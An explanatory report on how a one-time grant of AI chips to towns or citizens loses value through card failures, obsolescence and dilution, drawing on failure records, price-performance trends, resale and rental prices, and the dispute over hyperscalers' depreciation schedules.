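# Hardware depreciation and the renewal of distributed compute ownership

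## Why spread the ownership of AI chips, and why a single grant might not last

Distributed compute ownership is the idea that many people, towns, universities or countries should own the chips that artificial intelligence runs on, so that no single ruler or company controls them all. "Compute" is the industry's word for computing capacity, used both to train AI models (produce them from data) and to run them. Most versions begin with a transfer of chips, of rights to use chips, or of shares in companies that own chips. But some chips break, better ones come out every year or two, and the world's total stock has more than tripled each year since 2022. A holding that looks substantial on the day of the grant could therefore matter very little a few years later, unless its owner can keep paying for replacements.

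### Chips, data centres and their owners

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to do the enormous amount of simple arithmetic that AI models require. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Google designs its own, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings that provide power, cooling and fast connections between the chips.

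Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them is nearly useless. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, counts in H100-equivalents, named after a GPU that Nvidia launched in 2022. To convert another chip, Epoch AI divides its peak rate of 8-bit operations (a coarse, fast kind of calculation) by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because it is based on specifications, not on how well a chip does a particular job. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. An owner of old chips therefore falls behind faster at running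 agents than H100-equivalents suggest.

In January 2026 the world's stock of AI chips exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents and drew more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) implies a somewhat higher total of about 20 million at the end of 2025, since it puts Google's holding at around 5 million, or roughly a quarter of the world's compute. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reported that by July 2026 more than 60 very large data centres accounted for some 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of deployed compute, which implies a total near 44 million. That figure is rough because Liang's count includes sites still under construction, but it fits the trend. Emberson's *Global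 AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that pace 20 million in December becomes 40 million in July.

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own most of this stock. These hyperscalers, so called because of the size of their data centres, owned 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracked in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. (Epoch AI's data for early 2026 were not yet final when it made the comparison.) Chinese companies together held just over 5%, a share that has been falling, although the estimate leaves out smuggled chips. The combined share of all owners outside the five fell from 37% to 29%, even though their compute grew about sixfold over those seven quarters, assuming the total grew 3.3-fold a year.

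Owning AI chips is different from using them. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, by the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), yet both companies rented nearly all of this compute from cloud providers. Conversely, under a scheme for spreading ownership, a citizen might hold legal title to a chip that someone else runs, with no access to the building that houses it.

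### The argument from lost bargaining power

The political case for wider ownership starts from workers' power to strike. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) argues that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution perhaps in part because industry made it worth educating workers and brought them together in cities. Literate people living close together could organise, and they could strike if elites denied them political representation. After AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI and robots able to do essentially all the work that people do), strikes would no longer stop production. Citizens would then depend on a state that has little economic need of them, and on firms that might not stay obedient to that state. Owning the machines could restore citizens' leverage, because owners could switch off capital much as strikers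 withdraw their labour.

All this assumes that labour will lose its value, which economists do not take for granted. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* explains that labour has kept its value so far because machines and workers complement each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as people accumulate hammers, the return on each hammer falls and wages rise. For this reason capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20 and 40 percent. Labour's share could rise if AI leaves even a few important jobs that only people can do, but if it leaves none, nearly all income goes to whoever owns the machines. Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result in a theoretical model of an economy with AGI, where output grows with compute and labour's share of income tends to zero. Wages in that model settle at the cost of the compute that would reproduce the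 worker's output, so people could in principle earn a living and still have no bargaining power.

Capital is also far more concentrated than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, Trammell puts American incomes at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and publicly traded shares at well over 0.9. The rich save more and can buy into private companies that are closed to small investors, so the gap would tend to widen by itself. Trammell proposes a global, steeply progressive tax on capital. Spreading ownership is an alternative or a supplement to that tax.

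Trammell and Ho concede that the warning may be too fatalistic. Every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour earns little, above all the elderly, and taxpayers collectively support the system that punishes individual tax cheats. This is a serious reply, but the evidence comes from countries where most adults work or used to, and where governments still rely on taxing their earnings. It shows that people without bargaining power of their own can do well in a society where most others have some, but nobody has yet observed a society where almost no one has any.

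### The proposals

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the idea its best-known name. On a podcast in May 2024, he wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income, the policy of paying everyone a regular sum of cash. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes him as saying that everybody would get a slice of the compute of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Altman had backed a basic income experiment that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month, but TechSpot noted that he never gave further details of the compute version.

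Altman returned to the idea in February 2025 in *Three Observations*, where he wrote that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and said he was open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget". He also suggested an alternative, which was to drive the price of AI as low as possible. He estimated that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. If that continues, most people may never need to own a chip to use one. Cheap access addresses the worry about being left out, but does much less about the worry over power, since a supplier can withdraw a cheap service as easily as an expensive one.

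A third version dates from July 2025. According to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, Altman floated the "crazy idea" of dividing a portion of the world's AI capacity equally among all people, who could use, sell or pool their allotments. Dividing even the entire stock of twenty million H100-equivalents among about eight billion people would provide only one for every 400 people.

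These versions would hold their value differently over time. A slice of GPT-7's compute belongs to one generation of model, so its worth would depend on what happened when GPT-8 came out. A portion of the world's capacity would keep pace with growth, provided that somebody recalculated it as the total rose. The "compute budget" could be either. None of them clearly gives the recipient control of a physical machine, and Altman's more recent remarks suggest that control is part of what troubles him. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labour and capital. Altman, whose own company is among the most likely to control AI, said in August 2026 that he was worried that a handful of companies or people would end up doing so, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*.

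Trammell and Ho rank a wider set of proposals by how much control over capital each gives ordinary people. The weakest is philanthropy, which depends on the generosity of the robots' owners. Next is universal basic income, under which citizens control capital only by electing governments that tax and regulate firms. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, adds shareholder rights, so the state can vote on how a firm behaves and collect dividends even if the firm moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, citizens hold the shares and cast the votes themselves. The strongest proposal gives each citizen actual equipment, with a "kill switch" that lets the owner redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish, and that a badly made destruction mechanism in critical infrastructure would be very dangerous, but they include it to show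 what tangible control would mean. They also warn against reading the ranking too strictly, because an assertive public fund might do more for its citizens than millions of scattered shareholders, or than shares that carry no votes.

An obvious objection is that governments could give people cash and let them buy chips or shares if they want them. One Slashdot commenter compared universal basic compute to the farm lobby's support for welfare programmes that buy its produce. Trammell and Ho also make the comparison with food stamps, but they give several reasons why a transfer in kind might still be right. People may save too little because they grew up in a world where wages supported them. Large investors can get into deals that small ones cannot, and the state could install something like kill switches more cheaply than millions of owners acting separately. The reason most relevant to chips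 is that dispersed ownership may protect people other than the owner. If concentrated control of machines lets the richest dominate everyone else, part of the harm from selling a small holding falls on other people, so private buyers will hold less than would be good for all.

The 2026 debate has been far more about company shares than chips. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, quotes OpenAI's call for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. OpenAI describes its ideas as early and exploratory in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that President Trump planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans equity and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted half, though no legal mechanism existed. A month later,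 Altman was floating a 5% stake for US sovereign funds, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic has announced a Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, and *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) adds that its board may contribute another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value. Gardels also mentions an earlier Altman plan for a yearly tax of 2.5% of a large company's market value, payable in shares. That tax would recur every year, whereas a 5% stake is granted once. Even a single grant of shares, though, at least gives the holder a claim on whatever chips the company buys next, which owning a chip does not.

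### A town with 100 chips

Suppose a government gives a town 100 H100s at the end of 2025, with no promise of more. Each would sell for $20,000, so the gift is worth $2 million. (The prices and failure rate in this example are invented.) Three things then happen to the gift.

Five of the town's chips fail permanently in the first year. This loss of capacity is wear, and it leaves the town with 95 chips.

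Those 95 chips still work as fast as they did on the first day. But newer chips now do the same calculations for less money, so nobody will pay more than $15,000 for an H100. This loss of value in a machine that still works is called obsolescence. Together with the failures, it has reduced the value of the holding from $2 million to $1.425 million, and most of the loss comes from the chips that did not break.

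Meanwhile, other owners have been buying chips. If the world's stock grows 3.3-fold, from 20 million H100-equivalents to 66 million, the town's share falls from 5 parts in a million to about 1.4. Dilution alone would have cut the share to 1.5, even if all the town's chips had survived. Growth may be slowing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. If the total stock grew 2.5-fold instead, the town's share would still fall to 1.9 parts in a million.

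Obsolescence and dilution often happen together, because cheaper chips encourage people to buy more of them, but either can happen alone. If chips stopped improving while companies kept building data centres, the town's machines would hold their price but make up a shrinking share of total computing power. If better chips only replaced old ones and total computing power stayed the same, the town would keep its share even as the price of its machines fell.

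### Capacity, money or share

A one-time grant decays by every measure unless each owner can keep paying for replacements, but the size of the bill depends on what the grant is supposed to preserve. To keep its original capacity, the town has to replace five chips, for $75,000. To keep the original money value, it has to add $575,000 of chips, which at the new price would raise its capacity above the original, to about 133 H100-equivalents. To keep its share of the world's compute, it needs 330 H100-equivalents but has 95, and the missing 235 would cost about $3.5 million in a single year, more than the whole gift was worth.

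Each aim suits a different reason for making the grant. A town that wants to run AI for its own clinic and schools, whatever the big suppliers decide to do, needs a certain capacity, and better software may let the same chips do more each year. If the chips are meant to provide income or savings, their money value is the natural measure. If the grant is meant to make up for lost bargaining power, the town's share of the world's compute matters, because a strike works by stopping a large part of production. One town with five parts in a million has no such power, but thousands of towns that together owned 30% might. If they bought nothing more while the total grew 3.3-fold a year, their share would fall to 9% after one year and below 3% after two.

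## Measuring wear and obsolescence in a chip

The town with 100 chips lost money to wear and obsolescence in its first year, both at invented rates. Measuring actual wear requires counting dead chips, and only operators of large machines have enough chips for the count to give a useful rate. Obsolescence can be measured only from prices, because it doesn't physically change a chip.

### How many chips die in a year

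Engineers usually count cards, where a card is a GPU mounted on a board with its memory. The yearly failure rate is the number of cards that fail permanently divided by the card-years of operation (one card-year is one card running for a year, or two running for six months each). Counting every fault overstates this rate because most faults do not permanently disable a card. Many cards are also retired while they still work, so averaging the lifetimes of only the cards that failed greatly underestimates how long cards last.

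The most pessimistic estimate comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI might change the economy, takes a mean GPU life of 2.8 years from Titan and assumes that compute depreciates by 30% a year. If a working GPU has the same chance of failing each day and the mean life is 2.8 years, the fraction that survives a year is e^(−1/2.8), or 70%.

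Titan's own records do not support a loss of that size. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation. According to Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, its survival chart shows over 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled part of the machine still working after three years. A loss of 30% a year would have left only 34%. Good cooling does not explain the whole gap. *SSH-Net* (2026), which uses the Titan records to test a neural network for predicting failures, covers 19,319 GPUs from every part of the machine. Of these, 4,220 had a first failure while under observation and the other 78% had none. A loss of 30% a year would fit those numbers only if the average card had been under observation for about eight months. The 2.8-year figure may be the average age at failure of only the cards that failed.

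Titan's failures came in a wave that began in late 2015, peaked in 2016 and ended in early 2017. In *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System*, Wang, Oral and colleagues attribute most of them to an unusual manufacturing defect. The boards carried an unsuitable type of resistor, on which silver sulphide formed until it broke the circuit. The damage was permanent, and it affected idle cards as well as busy ones because a current through the resistor was enough to cause it.

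Heat also affected how long the cards lasted. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets from below, and cards near the top failed more often. Even within the bottom cage, by Goedecke's reading, more than 90% of the cards in the coolest positions survived six years, compared with a little over 60% in the warmest, or annual losses of just under 2% and about 8%.

An owner can improve cooling but can do very little about a bad resistor. For a scheme that hands out chips, a wave of failures may matter more than the average failure rate. If thousands of towns receive the same model from the same production run, a defect in one component could disable many of their machines in the same year, and a reserve sized for the average rate would run out.

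Meta's training of Llama 3, a large language model released in 2024, shows how newer chips behave under constant heavy load. The run used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, according to figures relayed by the market research firm TrendForce. GPU faults caused 148 of these, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused 72. The chips in a training run work in step, so a fault in one stops them all, whether the card has burnt out or only needs a restart. If each of those 220 faults had killed a different card, the loss would have been about 9% a year. The true rate was probably much lower, because the GPU faults include problems with NVLink, Nvidia's connection between neighbouring chips, which a reset can often clear.

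A cluster can log many errors while losing few cards. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) counted 63,253 errors over 855 days on 848 A100-generation cards in Delta, a research cluster at the University of Illinois. One bad card produced about 60% of them. Uncorrectable memory errors of the kind that normally leads to a replacement affected only six cards. Four cards ran out of spare memory for repairing themselves, and four had memory errors that spread beyond the program using the faulty address. Delta lost between 0.3% and 0.7% of its cards a year to bad memory, depending on how much these three groups overlap.

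Besides memory failures, Delta also had 31 cases in which the host computer lost contact with a card. Counting each as another dead card would raise the loss to 2.3% a year, but a loose connection is often the cause. So a replacement rate below 1% a year is believable for Delta, although Cui and colleagues counted errors, not replacements. Delta's cards were also used fairly lightly. Its A100s were busy about half the time, and its A40s, a cheaper model, about 40%.

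These records contradict a claim that has circulated widely since 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reported an unnamed Google specialist's view that a GPU in a busy data centre lasts one or two years, and three at most. Goedecke traced the quotation to an anonymous investor's post, probably taken from a paid interview, and found no data to support it. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired an A100 server, almost six years after that chip came out. Amazon has an interest in saying so and may keep spares, but the statement is hard to reconcile with a three-year maximum.

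A planner could reasonably assume that between 1% and 9% of cards will fail permanently each year. The low end suits moderate use and good cooling, and the high end suits heavy use or hot rooms. The town's invented 5% is in the middle. None of these records covers H100s or newer chips in old age, so the rate for a six-year-old H100 is still a guess.

Faults reduce usable capacity even when no card fails permanently. A typical Delta server was unavailable for about seven minutes a day, which hardly matters for small jobs but matters a lot for a job that needs every chip at once. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long training run on 800 GPUs and found that it needed 160 spares if each recovery took 40 minutes, but only about 40 spares if each took five minutes. Large owners can tolerate these faults. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* calculates that a run like Llama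 3's would need around 70 million GPUs before handling failures took up more of it than training did.

### How fast replacements get cheaper

Economists had to separate ageing from obsolescence in personal computers long before AI chips existed. *How Fast Do Personal Computers Depreciate?* used a large database of second-hand prices and found that a PC lost roughly half its remaining value with each year of use. One can measure the part of this loss due to age by comparing the prices of two machines with the same specification but different ages, sold on the same day, and the part due to cheaper replacements by following the price of a new machine of fixed quality from year to year.

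In *Why Do Computers Depreciate?*, Geske, Ramey and Shapiro (2004) separated the effects of ageing from those of obsolescence. They found that computers lost most of their value because replacements became cheaper, and that ageing contributed almost nothing. Some of the loss came from new software and networks designed for faster machines, which made old computers less useful even though they could still do everything they had done when new.

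For AI chips, the corresponding measure is price-performance, the computing performance that a dollar buys. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) used its growth to estimate that chips lose 28% of their value a year while training a model. The paper ignored hardware failures because their effect seemed small by comparison. It based the rate on an older trend in 32-bit performance, and noted that including the switch to lower-precision number formats would have made the rate higher.

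In August 2026 Epoch AI published a newer estimate, based on 24 kinds of chip. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the total peak performance of all the chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. It multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits in the calculation, so that a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision scores no higher. Performance per dollar rose by 49% a year on this measure, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

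If a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, the cost of a fixed amount of performance falls by a third (1 − 1/1.49 = 33%). An old chip that is otherwise as good as a new one should therefore lose a third of its value each year. The confidence interval gives a range of 26% to 40%.

Wear and obsolescence compound. If a fraction *w* of the cards fails in a year and the survivors lose a fraction *o* of their price, the holding keeps (1 − *w*) × (1 − *o*) of its value. With the town's 5% wear and Epoch AI's 33% price decline, the $2 million grant would be worth about $1.27 million after a year, a loss of 36%. With 1% wear the loss would be 34%, and with 9% it would be 39%. The large uncertainty about failure rates therefore has little effect on the holding's money value, although the failure rate alone determines how much of its capacity remains.

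### Spurts and the release schedule

Price-performance grows unevenly, with long slow periods that are not visible in the yearly average. From early 2023 to the middle of 2024 it grew only 6% a year, and then it roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At those rates, the owner of an old chip would have lost about 6% of its value a year in the first period and about 50% a year in the second.

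Nvidia releases a new family of chips about every two years, with an improved version in between. The dates in the table come from Bizety's *GPU Depreciation* and an anonymous wiki page of the same name, not an official schedule. The price-performance figures are Epoch AI's latest for each chip.

| Nvidia family | Date | Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
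| Ampere | 2020 | A100 | 0.65 |
| Hopper | 2022 | H100 | 1.00 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | GB200 | 1.76 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025–26 | GB300 | 2.33 |
| Rubin | 2026–27 | – | no estimate yet |

Buyers quickly abandon the old chip family. Sales of the H100 and its improved version, the H200, reached $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024. Five quarters later they had fallen to $0.6 billion, while sales of the two Blackwell chips in the table exceeded $47 billion. The date of a grant therefore matters. A town that received H100s in early 2023 had well over a year before much better value reached the market in quantity, but one that received them in the autumn of 2024 had only a few months.

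Epoch AI's estimate has limits, some of which matter for judging what an owner could sell. Like the H100-equivalent, it relies on specifications. It gives most chips a single price for their whole sales run, so it misses later discounts. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, though an outside buyer would probably pay more. This makes Google's TPU v6e look almost six times as good as an H100 per dollar.

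That last problem does not seem to drive the trend, though. The best-selling chip at the start of 2023 was Nvidia's H100, which scored 0.80 at its price then. At the end of 2025 it was Nvidia's GB300, which scored 2.33. That is an improvement of about 47% a year.

### What buyers pay for old chips

Second-hand prices are a check on these measures, since they reflect everything a buyer cares about and not only peak performance. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected them for two Nvidia chips. The V100 came out in May 2018 at $10,000 and cost $60 in March 2026, a fall of 99.4%. The 40-gigabyte A100 came out in May 2020 at $12,000 and had fallen by 84.2%, to $1,900, by March 2026. At a constant annual rate, the V100 lost about 48% of its remaining value each year, much like a PC, and the A100 lost about 27%.

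Cao and colleagues argue that the fall is not even but speeds up as a chip ages. They fitted the prices to a curve called a stretched exponential:

P(t) = P₀ · e^(−(t/τ)^β)

P₀ is the launch price, and t is the number of months since launch. τ is the time the price takes to fall to 37% of P₀, estimated at 48.3 months for the V100 and 61.7 months for the A100. β determines how the rate of loss changes with age. If β is 1, the chip loses the same percentage of its price every year, and if β is above 1, that percentage grows over time. The estimates of β are 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100.

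The curves pass almost exactly through the data, but this is weak evidence for them, because each has two adjustable numbers and only a few prices to match. The prices come from eBay listings, and there are none for the first three or four years, when the chips were still in use in large data centres. Cao and colleagues' own purchases do not fit their curve. They bought V100s in May 2024 for $215 each, while the curve gives about $715. A bulk discount might explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it.

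The curves become implausible outside the range of the data. The A100 curve implies that the chip lost only about 1% of its value in its first two years and that it will sell for about $10 in March 2028. Unlike the PC studies, the curves also cannot separate ageing from obsolescence, because they measure time from a model's launch and ignore the age and wear of each card. The fall in price is real, but the curves are a poor way to forecast what a new grant will be worth.

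The H100 has held its value better than the price-performance trend implies. Epoch AI puts its price at $30,000 in 2023, and Cao and colleagues give a second-hand price of $18,500 in March 2026. That is a loss of about 16% a year. At the 33% a year implied by the trend, the price would have fallen to roughly $10,000. Scarcity is a likely reason, since Cao and colleagues describe long delays for buyers of the newest chips, and someone who cannot get a new chip will pay more for an old one. A planner might assume a central rate of a third a year, with a lower rate while chips are scarce and a higher one once a model is several generations old. Resale prices are only part of the evidence on value, since most owners of AI chips earn money by renting them out or using them, not by selling them.

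### Why a working chip falls behind

The V100 has lost value faster than the trend in price-performance would suggest, partly because that trend counts the price of the chip but not the electricity to run it. Goedecke cites a comparison in which a B100, a Blackwell chip, draws twice the power of an A100 and does five times the work, which is 2.5 times as much work per unit of electricity. The gap is wider for a V100. Cao and colleagues ran a cluster of V100s for a year and estimate that, using average grid power, serving a model with 70 billion parameters on them caused more than 40 times the carbon emissions of current hardware for the same output. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the factor was about four.

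A working chip becomes worthless to anyone who can get a newer one once the electricity it needs for a given job costs more than the electricity and purchase price of the new chip combined. At that point, the old chip isn't worth running even if it is free. This happens sooner where the grid connection limits the power available, because every old chip uses power that a better one could use. Goedecke gives this as the reason Oak Ridge shut down Titan, which it could have kept running, in favour of its successor, Summit.

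Older chips are also limited by their memory, because a model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it, and models have grown. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. Two H100s with 80 gigabytes each can hold it, but it takes at least nine V100s with 16 gigabytes each, not counting the extra memory needed to run the model. Second-hand prices seem to reflect this. Cao and colleagues give a price of $1,900 for an A100 with 40 gigabytes and $5,800 for one that appears to be the 80-gigabyte version. If so, buyers pay about three times as much for a card of the same generation with twice the memory.

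The links between chips matter once a model is spread over many of them. Standard software often splits each layer of a model (one of the steps through which the data pass) across several chips, which must then exchange partial results at every layer. This works well on new chips with fast links but badly on old ones. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each V100 whole layers, so that it only had to pass its finished result to the next chip. This method needs far less traffic between chips, but they had to write their own software for it.

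Software support can also end while the hardware still works. A chip depends on its maker to update its drivers and program libraries, and on cloud companies and developers to keep testing their products with it. Ornncompute reports in *On GPU Depreciation* that Microsoft's Azure set retirement dates of August and September 2023 for its machines with three Nvidia chip models launched between 2014 and 2016, and September 2025 for those with V100s. That gave these chips seven to nine years in a commercial cloud. An owner can keep a chip running longer, as Cao and colleagues did, but they are computer scientists, and a town with 100 chips may not have anyone with the skills to do so.

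## What the market says about how long chips earn money

Microsoft's cloud offered V100s until about seven years after the chip's launch, but many investors believe that an AI chip loses most of its competitive value within two or three years. Anyone who receives chips as a grant needs to know which figure is closer to the truth, because seven years of income can cover much more of the price of a replacement than three years can.

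Companies that own chips publish estimates of how long they will use them, and investors have argued over those estimates for a year. Rental prices are better evidence of how long chips earn money, because they show what customers will pay for an old chip when they could rent a new one.

### What an accounting life is

A company that buys an expensive machine spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, which accountants call the machine's useful life. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip. If the owner assumes a useful life of four years, it reports an expense of $10,000 a year. Assuming eight years instead lowers the expense to $5,000 and raises reported profit by $5,000 a year, even though the chip and its customers are the same.

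Before spreading the cost of a chip, the owner subtracts the amount it expects to sell the chip for. Suppose one company plans to sell a $40,000 chip for $16,000 after three years, and another plans to run the same model for five years until it is worthless. The first spreads $24,000 over three years and the second $40,000 over five, so both report $8,000 a year in depreciation. Cooper (2026) makes this point in *Hyperscaler depreciation* to defend companies whose estimates differ. A chip's useful life is how long its owner plans to use it, so two owners of the same kind of chip can correctly choose different lives.

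### The dispute over five and six years

Amazon extended the period over which it depreciates servers from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), and by 2024 Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all using six. Among the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, CoreWeave also uses six years, Lambda five and Nebius four.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the American housing crash of 2008, called stretching the useful lives of hardware in company accounts "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that the large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) explains that Burry assumed the hardware needs replacing every two to three years, while the companies assume four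 to six in their accounts.

Two of those companies had already changed their estimates in opposite directions. In early 2025 Amazon cut the estimated useful life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology, especially in AI. It also took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it had decided to retire early. In the same round of annual results, Meta lengthened the estimated life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which raised its profits for 2025. Critics took the contrast as proof that managers pick whichever number suits them.

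Companies did not generally shorten server lives after Burry's attack or Amazon's cut. In September 2026, Cooper still put the usual server life at five or six years. Microsoft made a change that summer to spread the cost of certain data centres and offices over 25 years instead of 15, according to Digital Citizen. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) linked the change to the expense of Microsoft's AI construction. The change applies to buildings, so it is not evidence about the chips inside them.

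Nvidia answered Burry that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because that is how long they have seen chips stay in service. Nvidia sells more chips if buyers expect them to last, so its claim alone is weak evidence. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued at the DealBook Summit, a business conference, on 18 November 2026 that better software keeps even old hardware productive for longer.

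The charge of fraud looks weak. American accounting rules treat a useful life as an estimate, which managers may revise when they learn more. If the estimate is too long, the company still has to record the cost later, by writing off whatever remains when it retires the machines. But Cooper accepts that companies may well record too little depreciation on AI equipment in its early years. International rules require a company to depreciate each major part of an asset over its own life, as airlines do with an airframe and its engines. American rules don't require this, so a company can depreciate a short-lived part over the longer life of the whole asset.

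### What customers have paid since 2023

The rent for a chip depends on how long the customer commits to it. An on-demand customer pays by the hour and can leave at any time, while a customer on a one-year contract pays less per hour but usually pays part of the total in advance. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a composite of prices across the market, with the most weight on the largest clouds. It also gives a range for one-year contracts, which covers the middle half of prices.

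| Period | H100 composite ($ per hour) | H100 one-year contract ($ per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |
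| April 2026 | – | 2.10–2.70 |

The composite fell by 57% between late 2023 and October 2025. One-year contract prices fell by less, about 44% from the middle of the range in early 2023, and then recovered most of the loss in six months, while the composite barely moved. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that posted on-demand prices can mislead because clouds seldom change them. When demand rises, clouds run out of chips before they raise the price. On-demand H100s had sold out by February 2026. Customers rent most chips on contracts of six months or more, so the contract price is the better guide to what an owner earns.

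The rise continued after April. Ornn, a compute trading platform that publishes its own index, put the H100 at $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, up 22% in a month (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). This is a price for immediate use, so it is not comparable with the contract prices in the table. It had also swung between about $2.50 and more than $3 within the month.

The A100 is a harder test than the H100 because it is two years older. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* cites figures from the data firm Silicon Data showing that the A100 rented for about $1.35 an hour in mid-December 2025, compared with $2.10 for the H100. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that the A100's rent for immediate use rose 20% from March to September 2026. Over the same six months, the share of listed A100s with a paying customer rose from 74% to 90%, even though clouds listed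 13% more of them. Customers were therefore renting about 37% more A100 capacity than in March, more than six years after the chip came out. Ornn counts only chips that clouds offer on demand, not those on long contracts or those that companies keep for themselves.

These rents are evidence that a chip's earnings do not track the price of new computing power. If H100 rents had fallen by a third a year, in line with Epoch AI's trend in price-performance, a one-year contract that cost about $3.05 in early 2023 would have cost $0.92 in April 2026. The middle of the actual range was $2.40, a fall of 8% a year. Even at the low point of October 2025, before the shortage, rents had fallen by an average of only about 21% a year.

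Older chips have done worse. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the prices that 75 providers post. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for earlier generations. The mix of chips and providers behind each median changes from month to month, so small movements mean little, but a 40% drop during a shortage suggests that age does eventually lower a chip's rent.

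### Why rents rose in 2026

In 2025 most people in the market expected H100 rents to keep falling as Nvidia delivered Blackwell chips, which do the same work for much less, but demand grew faster than deliveries. SemiAnalysis attributes the growth to AI agents, which run for long periods and use far more computing than a chatbot, and to the spread of image and video generation. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about three months later. By March 2026 customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

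Supply was tight for other reasons too. Contract prices for some kinds of memory were heading for four or five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of the memory. Some cloud companies postponed or cancelled new data centres as a result. Data centre builders also had to compete for power equipment such as gas turbines. All this favoured owners whose chips were already running. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same price as two or three years earlier, and some committed to H100s until 2028.

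Better models also raised the value of an hour on an old chip, because customers pay for the output, and an H100 running a 2026 model can write software that no 2023 model could have written. The newest chips may still produce that software more cheaply, but the H100's rent can rise if the value of the work grows faster than the newer chips' cost advantage. Software improvements have a similar effect. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) quotes analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro, who estimate that software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. But if every A100 does twice the work, the market also has more capacity to sell, and rents stay up only while demand grows faster than capacity.

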